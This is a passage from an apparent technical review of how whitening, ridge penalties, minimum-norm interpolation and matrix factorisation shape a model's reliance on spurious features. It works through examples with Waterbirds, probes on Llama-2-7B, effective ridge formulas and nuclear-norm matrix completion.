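The main tests use *linear probes*, which are linear models fitted to the internal outputs of a trained network. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is the presence of a negation word, which is more common in contradictions. The team then fitted logistic regression with a ridge penalty to each network's final layer, choosing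 the penalty without group labels.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. It also produced a significant gain on CelebA but no significant change on MultiNLI. Average accuracy over equally weighted groups followed the same pattern, so the gains were not offset by losses in the other groups. Results were similar with newer networks, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

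The Rayleigh quotients partly support the explanation. Without preprocessing, the probes relied on the directions with the largest variance, and whitening shifted them to directions with much smaller variance. On MultiNLI the same shift brought no improvement, perhaps because negation is not a high-variance feature or because the task requires the model to use negation.

The standardised probes are harder to explain. Standardising also lowered the quotient, though by less than whitening did. Yet judging from the two Waterbirds figures, it reduced worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. A lower quotient is therefore not enough to make a classifier more robust, and what the high-variance directions represent matters more than how much weight the classifier puts on them.

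Whitening added less to methods that already target spurious features:

| Method | How it fits the probe | Effect of adding whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | On data with equal-sized groups | Better on Waterbirds, no significant change elsewhere |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | With more weight on examples the network finds hard | Better on Waterbirds, no significant change elsewhere |
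| NeuronTune | After removing features that are large on misclassified examples | Better than standardising on Waterbirds, 0.8 points worse on MultiNLI |

The table shows worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that whitening had little further effect because these methods had, in most cases, already moved the probes away from high-variance directions.

### Spurious directions with low variance

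Whitening is the wrong treatment if the misleading directions have little variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) describes such a case. Researchers often use linear probes to find where a network represents a quantity, but a probe can predict the quantity from a direction that the network never uses. Emneby and colleagues tested for this by changing the network's activity along the probe's direction and checking whether the network's output changed accordingly.

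For regression with a ridge penalty λ, the weight on principal direction k is

wₖ = covₖ / (λₖ + λ/n),

where covₖ is the sample covariance between that direction and the label. Even a direction unrelated to the label has some covariance with it by chance, typically σ_y√λₖ/√n, where σ_y is the standard deviation of the label. With no penalty, its weight is therefore about

σ_y / √(nλₖ),

which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero instead.

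They probed Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 internal features at the layer they studied, for the birth years of 8,000 people. They tested a direction by copying one person's value along it into the model's activations for another person and checking whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the first person's. For comparison, they trained a direction to change the output as strongly and accurately as possible.

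| Direction | Variance along it | Angle to the reference | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.02 | 84.7° | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 3.83 | 26.3° | 7.1 |
| Reference | 8.28 | 0° | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe's error of 13.7 is the same as the error when nothing is changed, so the direction it found had essentially no effect on the output. This probe fitted its training data better than the ridge probe did but performed worse on held-out people.

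Testing on held-out data does not always reveal the problem. In a small transformer trained on an artificial language, the unpenalised probe also predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalised probe, but it still had almost no influence on the output. More than 90% of its squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸.

The ridge probe's weights depended on how features related to the label as well as on their variance. In Llama, the top principal direction had a variance of 25,570, but the best ridge probe gave it little weight because it had little to do with birth year. A very large penalty makes each feature's weight proportional to its covariance with the label rather than to its variance. In Llama, increasing the penalty beyond the best value moved the probe away from the reference again.

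### When each account applies

Holstege and colleagues consider how little weight a direction needs to change the output, while Emneby and colleagues consider how large its weight becomes. A large weight may barely affect predictions if its direction hardly varies. Multiplying the chance weight σ_y/√(nλₖ) by the direction's standard deviation √λₖ gives σ_y/√n, which is the same for every direction. The large weight does harm if someone uses the weights to steer a network, or if the direction varies more in use than in training.

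The formulas also differ in what determines the weights:

| Type of fit | What determines the weights | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised regression, d below n | The data alone | Large chance weights on low-variance directions; rescaling has no effect on predictions |
| Minimum-norm regression, d above n | The data along the directions that the training inputs span, and the norm elsewhere | Large features, but also large weights on spanned directions with little sample variance |
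| Max-margin classification | The norm, among all weights that give margins of at least 1 | High-variance directions, even with d below n |
| Ridge regression | The data and the penalty together | High-variance directions among those that correlate with the label |

The minimum-norm regression in the second row can show both effects at once. Scale affects the fit in the example with input (1, 3), where the training data span a single direction that points mostly along the larger feature. The solution also gives each spanned direction the weight covₖ/λₖ, as unpenalised regression does, so small sample variances still produce large weights. Such variances are most common when d is close to n.

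A ridge penalty multiplies the unpenalised weight on each direction by λₖ/(λₖ + λ/n), where λₖ is the direction's variance. In the Llama experiment, λ/n was 1.25, so a direction with variance 0.02 kept under 2% of its weight and one with variance 3.83 kept about 75%. The penalty therefore removes misleading directions if they have low variance, but if a spurious background has high variance, the penalty barely changes its weight while reducing the weight on lower-variance core features.

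Whitening before the Llama regression would have cancelled the benefit of the ridge penalty. With every variance equal to 1, the penalty shrinks all weights by the same factor, so the probe would point in the same direction as the unpenalised one. Whitening therefore helps when the problem is a high-variance spurious feature, but is harmful when the penalty is needed to suppress low-variance ones.

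A model can also favour the majority for reasons other than the norm. Lim and colleagues derived the best least-squares fit for data in clusters, where the norm plays no role. Suppose the clusters have perpendicular centres at distance 1 from the origin and a variance of 0.05 in every direction. The output is then 90% of the correct value at the centre of a cluster with 47.5% of the data, but only 33% at the centre of one with 2.5%. If the clusters had no internal variance, both would be 100%. They also show that this preference for the majority can persist even when training penalises large margins.

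### Shrinking a spurious direction

If we know which direction is spurious, we can shrink it instead of equalising all of them. Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, calculate that multiplying a direction by ε, a number between 0 and 1, raises the penalty on using it from λ to λ/ε² and leaves the penalty on perpendicular directions at λ. The penalty rises because the model needs 1/ε times the weight to get the same effect.

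In their worked example, the spurious correlation disappears at test time, and shrinking the spurious direction always lowers the test error when λ is positive. This benefit vanishes as λ goes to zero, because the model can enlarge the weight by 1/ε to compensate without penalty. In their simulations, shrinking had almost no effect at λ = 10⁻⁶ and helped most at intermediate penalties. It hurt when the direction they shrank was also the core direction. In one such case, reducing it to a tenth of its size raised the error from 0.67 to 0.86.

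The result for zero penalty assumes that the data determine all the weights, so it does not apply to a minimum-norm solution with undetermined weights. In the opening example, multiplying the second feature by ε < 1 changes the ratio of the two contributions from 1:9 to 1:9ε², although there is no explicit penalty. As λ goes to zero, both penalties vanish but their ratio stays at 1/ε², and this ratio still affects which exact fit is reached in the ridgeless limit. Shrinking a spurious feature can therefore reduce an interpolating model's reliance on it even without an explicit penalty, as long as more than one set of weights fits the data exactly.

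### Information lost by whitening

The variances that whitening removes can also help a model generalise. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove that a network's predictions depend on the inputs only through the inner products between examples if its first layer connects every input to every unit and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. When there are at least as many features as examples, whitening makes all training examples perpendicular, so their inner products no longer indicate which examples are similar.

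If the whitening also uses the test inputs, the network does no better than chance. If it uses only the training inputs, the network can still generalise by comparing each test input with them, but less well than without whitening. This gap shrinks slowly as the number of examples, n, grows relative to the number of features, d. On CIFAR-10, Wadia and colleagues still found a gap of about 20% with ten times as many examples as features.

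For linear least squares with d below n, whitening changes the training path but not the final solution. Gradient descent on the original data learns high-variance directions first, so stopping early can leave out noise in the low-variance ones. On whitened data, it learns all directions at the same speed. Partly equalising the speeds can work better than either extreme. A training method that equalised only the highest-curvature directions gave a lower test loss than ordinary gradient descent at some settings.

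*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that the effect of whitening language model outputs depended on the model and the task, and advised against it for classification. These results are for ordinary test accuracy, so they are consistent with the gains on Waterbirds. A high-variance background can raise accuracy on data like the training set while lowering it on the worst group.

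Muon, a recent optimiser for training large networks, can have a similar equalising effect because it gives every direction in a weight update the same strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the stronger digit feature first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

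## Ridgeless regression and its implicit ridge penalty

A ridge penalty favours high-variance directions, so it can push a regression towards a spurious feature. Ridgeless regression, the limit as the penalty goes to zero, avoids this when examples outnumber features. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of this implicit penalty is the effective ridge, τ.

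In this section, ridge regression minimises the *average* squared error plus λ‖w‖², so λ here corresponds to λ/n in the previous section.

### How spare features act as a penalty

In the idealised model of Sagawa and colleagues, with perpendicular noise lists of squared length L, memorising a leftover error rᵢ adds rᵢ²/L to the squared norm. With w as the weights on the informative features alone, the minimum-norm fit minimises

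‖w‖² + (1/L)·Σ rᵢ².

Multiplying by L/n gives

(1/n)·Σ rᵢ² + (L/n)·‖w‖²,

which is ridge regression on the informative features with a penalty of L/n. The full model fits every training label exactly, but its informative weights are those of a regression that leaves errors and pays for large weights. Memorisation makes up the difference.

Real noise lists are not quite perpendicular, and real features do not divide so neatly. In general, τ is the solution of

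τ = λ + (τ/n)·Σ λₖ/(λₖ + τ),

where λₖ is again the variance along principal direction k. For ridgeless regression with d > n, λ is zero and the equation becomes

Σ λₖ/(λₖ + τ) = n.

Each term is the fraction of the true weight that the fit keeps along one direction. These fractions add up to n because n examples span only n directions. If there are fewer features than examples, the sum can't reach n, and τ is zero.

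When all d features are independent with variance 1, the condition is d/(1 + τ) = n, so

τ = d/n − 1.

We can check this against the noiseless case, where the minimum-norm fit was the projection of the true weights onto the directions spanned by the training inputs. A random projection onto n of d dimensions keeps a fraction n/d of each weight on average. Ridge regression with unlimited data keeps the same fraction, 1/(1 + τ). In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain that the minimum-norm fit stays biased even at λ = 0 because, as d grows, the training inputs span less and less of the space containing the true weights.

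The equivalence goes well beyond averages. Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, proved that when n and d are large and in proportion, the fitted weights behave like

(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σw* + Gaussian noise,

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the features and w* the true weights. The first term is what ridge regression with penalty τ would give with unlimited data. Their result holds all the way down to λ = 0 when d > n, so it covers the minimum-norm interpolator.

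### Two correlated features

Let a core feature and a spurious feature both have variance 1 and correlation α, and let the label depend only on the core feature, so the true weights are (1, 0). Ridge regression with penalty τ and unlimited data gives

core weight: (1 + τ − α²) / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

spurious weight: ατ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

For α = 0.9:

| τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight / core weight |
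|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

The pattern arises because the penalty shrinks the weights by different amounts along the data's two principal directions. The true weights (1, 0) are the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½), which lie along these directions. The data have variance 1.9 along the first and 0.1 along the second, so a penalty of 0.1 keeps 1.9/2.0, or 95%, of the first part and 0.1/0.2, or 50%, of the second. The resulting weights are (0.475 + 0.25, 0.475 − 0.25), or (0.725, 0.225). The spurious weight becomes positive because the penalty shrinks the second part more than the first, so the two parts no longer cancel.

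The spurious weight peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), which is 0.436 here. Beyond that, both weights shrink, but the ratio of the spurious weight to the other keeps rising towards α. Only the relative weights matter for a classifier, so a larger penalty always makes it rely more on the spurious feature.

To see the same thing without an explicit penalty, suppose that 800 features form 400 independent pairs like this one, and that the label depends on the core feature of a single pair. Solving for τ at λ = 0 gives these average weights on that pair:

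| Training examples | τ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 800 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.084 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When there are twice as many features as examples, ridgeless regression is exactly at the peak. Label noise makes the weights from any one sample vary around these averages, and they vary most when n is close to 800.

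### A measure of reliance

Bombari and Mondelli, in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend this to any number of core features z and spurious features s. They measure reliance by

C = Cov(f(z̃, s), y),

where f is the model's output, y is the label that belongs with s, and z̃ comes from an unrelated example. In a picture of a boat on blue water, this means replacing the boat with an object from some other picture and keeping the water. If the output still tends to match the label of the original picture, the model is using the water. In the two-feature example, C is α times the spurious weight, or about 0.20 at τ = 0.1.

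The measure also gives a lower bound on the harm. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on such mixed inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.27 for C = 0.5.

With no penalty and at least as many examples as features, Bombari and Mondelli show that the expected reliance is zero. Least squares then gives

w = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε,

where ε is the label noise. The true weights w* are zero on every spurious feature, and the noise term averages to zero. A particular sample can still produce some reliance by chance, but its size shrinks as n and d grow with n much larger than d.

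For λ > 0, they prove that C is close to

w*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣw*,

where P keeps the spurious entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The formula multiplies each spurious feature's ridge weight by its covariance with the label and adds up the products. The theorem assumes Gaussian data with n and d in proportion, though a version with weaker guarantees allows other light-tailed distributions.

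This theorem holds for d above or below n, but it excludes λ = 0. Its proof applies Han and Xu's result to C, which is a linear function of the weights. That result also covers λ = 0 when d > n, so the same argument gives the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator.

### What makes a spurious feature attractive

The key quantity is S, the covariance that the spurious features still have once we know the core features. In the two-feature example it is 1 − α², or 0.19. Bombari and Mondelli prove three upper bounds on C:

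- the strength of the covariance between core and spurious features;
- a bound proportional to 1/τ, because a large penalty shrinks the whole output;
- a bound proportional to τ, which grows with the largest variance of the spurious features and falls as the smallest variance in S grows.

At α = 0.9 and τ = 0.1 the third is the tightest, at 0.43. The true value is 0.20.

The role of spurious variance is easiest to see with the correlation held fixed. If the spurious feature has variance v instead of 1, the formula becomes

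C = α²τ / (1 − α² + τ + (τ + τ²)/v).

For the same α and τ, C is 0.11 at v = 0.25, 0.20 at v = 1 and 0.26 at v = 4. The model relies more on a larger spurious feature, as max-margin classifiers did, but this reliance levels off as v grows.

The paper's tests don't separate this effect from others. In the Gaussian simulations, the researchers raised the largest spurious variance while keeping S fixed, which also raises the correlation from 0.71 at v = 1 to 0.87 at v = 2 when S is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they used 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks, treated the central square as the core and the border as spurious, and added noise to the border so that no direction dominated its variance. Reliance on the border fell as they added noise. But the noise also hid the water and the road, so it made the border less predictive of the class as well as spreading out its variance. The result is consistent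 with the theory but doesn't show that the spread of variance caused the drop in reliance.

### The best penalty for ordinary test error

People usually choose λ to minimise error on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, this choice leads to positive reliance on spurious features.

Their argument compares two curves, test error and C. When d < n, test error first falls as λ rises from zero, because the penalty suppresses label noise, then rises as the penalty removes too much of the true weights. If the core features are uncorrelated with variance 1, C rises with τ at least until τ² reaches the smallest variance in S. In the two-feature case, C peaks exactly at that point, √(1 − α²). With enough examples per feature, test error starts to rise before C can start to fall, so the best λ lies where C is still rising.

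For the 400 pairs with α = 0.9 and label noise of variance 0.25, the theorem's condition for "enough" examples is more than 1,000 per feature, but its conclusion holds with far fewer. With 2,000 examples, or 2.5 per feature, the formulas give a test error of 0.417 at λ = 0 and a minimum of 0.343 near λ = 0.10, where τ is 0.14. Choosing the penalty by test error therefore raises the average spurious weight from zero to 0.26, most of the way to its peak of 0.31. In the researchers' experiments, reliance kept rising until λ was about 1 on Gaussian data and about 10 on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which most zeros are blue and most ones red. At penalties around 0.1, test error was still falling and reliance was still rising.

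The spurious feature contains no information about the label that the core feature lacks. It helps because the data vary so little along the contrast between the two features that estimating that contrast mostly adds noise. Sharing the weight between them is a reasonable compromise as long as the correlation holds. Better tuning methods have the same target, so they don't address this problem. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) proposes one such method, which computes the best λ directly.

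The proof of this trade-off assumes n > d, so it only suggests what happens for interpolating models. When d > n, τ is already positive at λ = 0 and may exceed its best value. For example, Hastie and colleagues found that test error is lowest at λ = 0 when d is much larger than n and the true weights lie along a few high-variance directions. When the true weights have no preferred direction, a positive penalty always gives lower test error.

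### Random features bring the penalty back

When linear regression has fewer inputs than examples, its expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero at λ = 0. But a two-layer network that Bombari and Mondelli trained on Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10 still relied on it with almost no penalty. They explain the difference with a random-features model like Sagawa and colleagues', except that theirs applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each of the p fixed random combinations of the inputs. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, the model fits every training label, even if a linear model on the original inputs could not.

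The nonlinear function splits into a linear part and a remainder. The linear part preserves the similarities between examples. The remainders of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can use them to memorise, just as it could use the noise lists above. In symbols, the matrix of inner products between the training examples' random features is close to

p·(μ₁²·XXᵀ/d + μ̃²·I),

where μ₁² is the strength of the linear part and μ̃² that of the remainder. The second term is what a ridge penalty would add. At λ = 0, the model therefore matches linear regression on the original inputs with penalty

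(μ̃²/μ₁²)·(d/n).

According to the theorem, the two models give nearly the same output on almost any new input, including one from a different distribution. Earlier results of this kind were weaker, matching only training and test error. The match on individual inputs makes the theorem useful for C, which depends on mixed inputs that never occur in training. The theorem assumes that p grows faster than n, that d and n are in proportion, and that the nonlinear function is odd, like tanh. It is the only theorem in the paper that directly covers an interpolating model without an explicit penalty.

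The researchers compared two nonlinear functions on Gaussian data with 2,000 examples and 800 inputs. For tanh, μ̃²/μ₁² is about 0.1, which gives a penalty of about 0.04 (the paper rounds it to 0.05). The other function was almost linear, with a ratio and a penalty one tenth as large. At λ = 0, the tanh model clearly relied on the spurious features, while the almost linear model showed practically no reliance on them. For the 400 pairs, a penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a spurious weight of 0.17.

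So a model can have far more examples than it needs to identify the core feature and still go back to relying on the spurious one when it has enough capacity to interpolate. This pattern may not carry over exactly to fully trained networks, because training also changes their first layer.

### Benign overfitting

An interpolating model fits the noise in its labels, yet its predictions can be close to the best possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, call this benign overfitting and characterise when it happens for the minimum-norm solution. The number of directions that don't matter for prediction must greatly exceed the number of examples, so that the memorised noise spreads thinly over them. In the notation of Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, the error due to label noise is roughly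 proportional to

k/n + n/R,

where k is the number of important directions and R the effective number of unimportant ones. The important directions behave as if under a ridge penalty. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, write it as λ plus the total variance of the unimportant directions divided by n, which is the L/n of the memorisation argument.

Benign overfitting concerns average error on the training distribution, which can be low even when the model relies on a spurious feature. For example, suppose the training data has 1,000 examples, one pair of features with α = 0.9, 11,000 independent noise features of variance 0.01 each, and label noise of variance 0.25. Then L = 110 and L/n = 0.11. The exact equation gives τ = 0.10, slightly less than L/n because the noise lists are not quite perpendicular. The minimum-norm model fits all the noisy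 labels, and its test error is only 0.042 above the unavoidable 0.25, but it places a weight of 0.225 on the spurious feature.

Low test error does limit the size of the spurious weight. A spurious weight of c adds at least c²(1 − α²) to the test error, even with the best core weight. If the test error exceeds the unavoidable error by E, then c is at most √(E/(1 − α²)). This limit loosens as the correlation gets stronger. In this example, raising α to 0.99 reduces the pair's own contribution to the error from 0.015 to 0.006, while the spurious weight rises to 0.43.

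The theory of benign overfitting describes a limit in which the extra error vanishes. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, note that the error can't vanish if d and n grow in proportion, so d has to grow faster than n. In the benign overfitting limit, τ goes to zero, and so does the spurious weight if α is fixed. This result doesn't guarantee a small spurious weight in a finite sample, or when the correlation strengthens as the data grow.

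### When the correlation reverses

Mallinar and colleagues studied minimum-norm models whose test inputs have different variances from the training inputs, along the same principal directions. Each direction's contribution to the error changes by the ratio of its test variance to its training variance. If the important directions change by a factor a and the unimportant ones by a factor b, the error due to label noise becomes roughly proportional to

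a·k/n + b·n/R.

When R is much larger than n, the second term is small and even a large b does little harm. Such a model is more robust to noise added in unimportant directions. Their tests on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Blurring the test images, which reduces variance, lowered the error of linear interpolating models, while adding pixel noise raised it.

Reversing a spurious correlation fits their framework. Changing α from 0.9 to −0.9 keeps the pair's principal directions but swaps their variances, 1.9 and 0.1. The total variance stays the same, so comparing totals would not reveal the change. In the example with 11,000 noise features, the error due to noise rises only from 0.027 to 0.028, but the error due to the wrong weights on the pair rises from 0.015 to 0.238. This second error is sixteen times as large because the model kept only half of the true weight along a direction that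 now has 19 times the variance.

Mallinar and colleagues prove bounds on that second part, the bias, but they classify shifts as harmful or helpful using the noise part, because they found the bias negligible in their experiments. With spurious features, the bias can be much larger than the noise part, so their finding that overparameterisation improves robustness does not carry over to a reversed correlation.

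If the implicit penalty causes the problem, one remedy is to reduce it by making λ negative, which lowers τ. The formula for the ridge weights still works as long as λ is not too negative. With a negative λ, the model overshoots its training labels instead of matching them. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, allow negative values of λ and look for the one that gives the lowest error on a shifted test distribution.

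Putting the example into their error formula gives:

| λ | τ | Spurious weight | Extra error, correlation 0.9 | Extra error, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.047 (best for 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.036 | 0.355 |
| 0 (minimum norm) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.042 | 0.266 |
| −0.034 (best for −0.9) | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.211 |

The best penalty changes sign when the correlation does. Even the best negative penalty leaves most of the damage, because lowering τ further would add too much error from label noise. Finding that penalty also requires knowing how the test data differ from the training data.

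Patil and colleagues prove when such a sign change can occur. If the inputs shift but the true weights do not, a negative penalty is never best when d < n, because τ is already zero at λ = 0, leaving no implicit penalty to subtract. When d > n, a negative penalty can be best, for example if the training features have equal variance and the test data vary most along the true weights. They also prove that if the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the best λ is positive and doesn't depend on the test inputs. This result doesn't cover spurious features, because their true weights are zero by definition.

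They used ridge regression to predict the value of the digit in each MNIST image and removed some digits from the test set only. The best λ was 1.03 with every digit present, 0.48 without the fours, zero without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours.

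## Matrix factorisation and other norms

So far, gradient descent has adjusted each weight of the model directly, which is why training from zero ends at the smallest Euclidean norm. A network with two or more layers multiplies weights together. The product can still be a linear model with the same range of possible predictions, but gradient descent on the factors tends to reach a different exact fit. That fit may ignore a spurious feature that the Euclidean solution uses, or rely on it more.

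### Squared weights and the ℓ1 norm

A simple factorised model writes each weight as a difference of two squares,

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and trains the u's and v's. The second square is there to allow negative weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, start every uᵢ and vᵢ at the same number δ, so that all the weights wᵢ start at zero.

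The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows by a percentage at each step instead of a fixed amount. With one training example and very small steps, the weights always have the form

wᵢ = 2δ²·sinh(k·xᵢ),

where k moves away from zero until the model fits the label. The function sinh(z) is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. If δ is large, a small k is enough, so the weights are proportional to the features, as in the Euclidean minimum. If δ is small, k has to become large, and the weight on the largest feature outgrows the rest. For the input (1, 3) and label 1 from the section on feature scale, the formula gives:

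| Starting size δ | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | First feature's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.324 | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.333 | 0.15% |

The limit as δ goes to zero is (0, 1/3), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, |w1| + |w2|. Its ℓ1 norm is 1/3, compared with 0.4 for the Euclidean solution.

With any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

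Σ δ²·q(wᵢ/δ²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, which gives the Euclidean norm. For large z it grows like |z|·ln|z|, which gives the ℓ1 norm as δ goes to zero. Researchers call the first case the kernel regime and the second the rich regime.

Convergence to the ℓ1 norm as δ shrinks can be extremely slow. If the input is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 3), the smaller feature still gets 45% as much weight as the larger one at δ = 0.01. Reducing that to 1% requires a δ of about 10⁻¹¹. Using cubes or higher powers instead of squares speeds up the transition without changing the limit.

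Uneven starting values matter only in the kernel regime, where they act like a change of units. Suppose u and v start three times as high for the first feature as for the second. For the input (1, 3), large starting values then give the weights (1/2, 1/6), so each feature supplies half of the output. Vanishingly small starting values give (0, 1/3) with or without this imbalance.

### When sparsity drops a spurious feature and when it selects one

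Minimising the ℓ1 norm favours solutions in which most weights are zero. If the d features are independent Gaussians and the label depends on only r of them, the ℓ1 solution predicts well with on the order of r·log d examples, while the Euclidean solution needs on the order of d. With enough data of this kind, the ℓ1 solution puts little weight on irrelevant features.

How much the minimum-norm solution relies on a redundant feature depends on which core features that feature combines and which ones determine the label. Suppose there are four core features, the training examples span all four dimensions, and the spurious feature s is the sum of the four. If the label is the first core feature alone, giving s a weight of c requires cancelling the other three, and the ℓ1 norm is |1 − c| + 4|c|. This is smallest at c = 0, so the ℓ1 solution gives s no weight, while the Euclidean solution gives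 it a weight of 0.2. If the label is also the sum of all four, the ℓ1 norm is 4|1 − c| + |c|, which is smallest at c = 1. The ℓ1 solution then uses only s, while the Euclidean solution gives s a weight of 0.8.

Duplicated features also affect the ℓ1 and Euclidean solutions differently. With a core feature of size 1.1 and nine identical copies of a spurious feature of size 1, the Euclidean solution gets 88% of its output from the copies. Sharing weight among copies doesn't reduce the ℓ1 norm, so the ℓ1 solution uses only the core feature, which is the largest input. If the spurious feature were instead a single input of size 1.2, the ℓ1 solution would use only that.

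The ℓ1 norm also makes it harder to memorise examples through many small noise features. In the example based on Puli and colleagues' task, with 1,000 training examples, 100 of them in the minority, and 2,000 noise features, the Euclidean max-margin classifier got about 91% of new minority examples wrong. The smallest ℓ1 norm with the same margins gives a classifier that gets none of them wrong, for the following reason:

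1. A weight of 1 on the core feature fits every training example, at an ℓ1 norm of 1.
2. Each unit of weight on the core feature raises the average minority margin by 1. A unit of weight on a noise feature raises it by at most about 0.36, the largest of 2,000 random averages that each have a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Replacing core weight with memorisation therefore always increases the norm, no matter how large the spurious feature is.

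The argument requires more than about a dozen minority examples and a core feature that is always right. With fewer examples, some noise feature is likely to match their labels so well by chance that it raises their average margin by more than 1 per unit of weight. When the core feature is noisy, as in Sagawa and colleagues' model, the large norm needed for memorisation pushes the solution towards the spurious feature.

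This comparison applies in the limit of very small initialisation. Woodworth and colleagues note that, for the logistic loss, the bias of a model built from D-th powers corresponds to the ℓ2/D norm, which is the ℓ1 norm when D = 2.

### Filling in a missing matrix entry

The same question arises when the weights form a matrix. In matrix completion, a standard test problem for implicit bias, a model is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to predict the rest. Infinitely many matrices match the training entries.

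Three measures of a matrix are relevant here, and all of them depend on its singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the Euclidean norm of the entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

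Suppose a 2×2 matrix has rows (x, 2) and (2, 1), where x is missing. The squared Frobenius norm is x² + 9. The rank drops to 1 when the rows are proportional, at x = 4. For a 2×2 matrix, the squared nuclear norm is the squared Frobenius norm plus twice the size of the determinant, so here it is

x² + 9 + 2|x − 4|,

which is smallest at x = 1.

| Missing entry | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
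|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.12 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Gradient descent on the entries of a matrix W leaves a missing entry at its starting value of 0, because that entry doesn't affect the training loss. In a factorised model, W = UV, each entry of W shares parameters with others, so fitting the observed entries changes the missing one too.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

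In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) trained factorised models to recover 50×50 symmetric matrices of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. Such a matrix has 1,275 free entries, and the factors were large enough to represent any rank. Gradient descent still recovered the matrices well when it took small steps and started near zero. The researchers conjectured that, as the step size and starting point approach zero, gradient descent always ends at the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

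They proved this for measurement matrices that commute (the order of multiplication doesn't matter), provided the limit exists and fits the data. The squared-weight model is the special case where all the matrices are diagonal, which makes the nuclear norm the ℓ1 norm of the diagonal.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017) proves a second case. Gradient descent from a small initialisation can approximately recover a d×d matrix of rank r if it has on the order of d·r² random measurements, up to logarithmic factors. The proof allows steps of ordinary size, but it requires the restricted isometry property, meaning that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

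Under that condition, however, the true matrix has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm among the exact fits. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the result could therefore reflect a preference for either one. Separating the two requires so few observations that the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm isn't the true matrix.

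Arora and colleagues ran such tests on 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, factorisations of every depth matched the nuclear-norm solution. With few observed entries, they produced matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that counts small singular values only partly. The factorisations also predicted the missing entries better than the nuclear-norm solution did, and those with three or four factors did better than those with two.

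The explanation lies in how fast the singular values grow. For a product of N factors, Arora and colleagues prove that each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

N·σ^(2 − 2/N),

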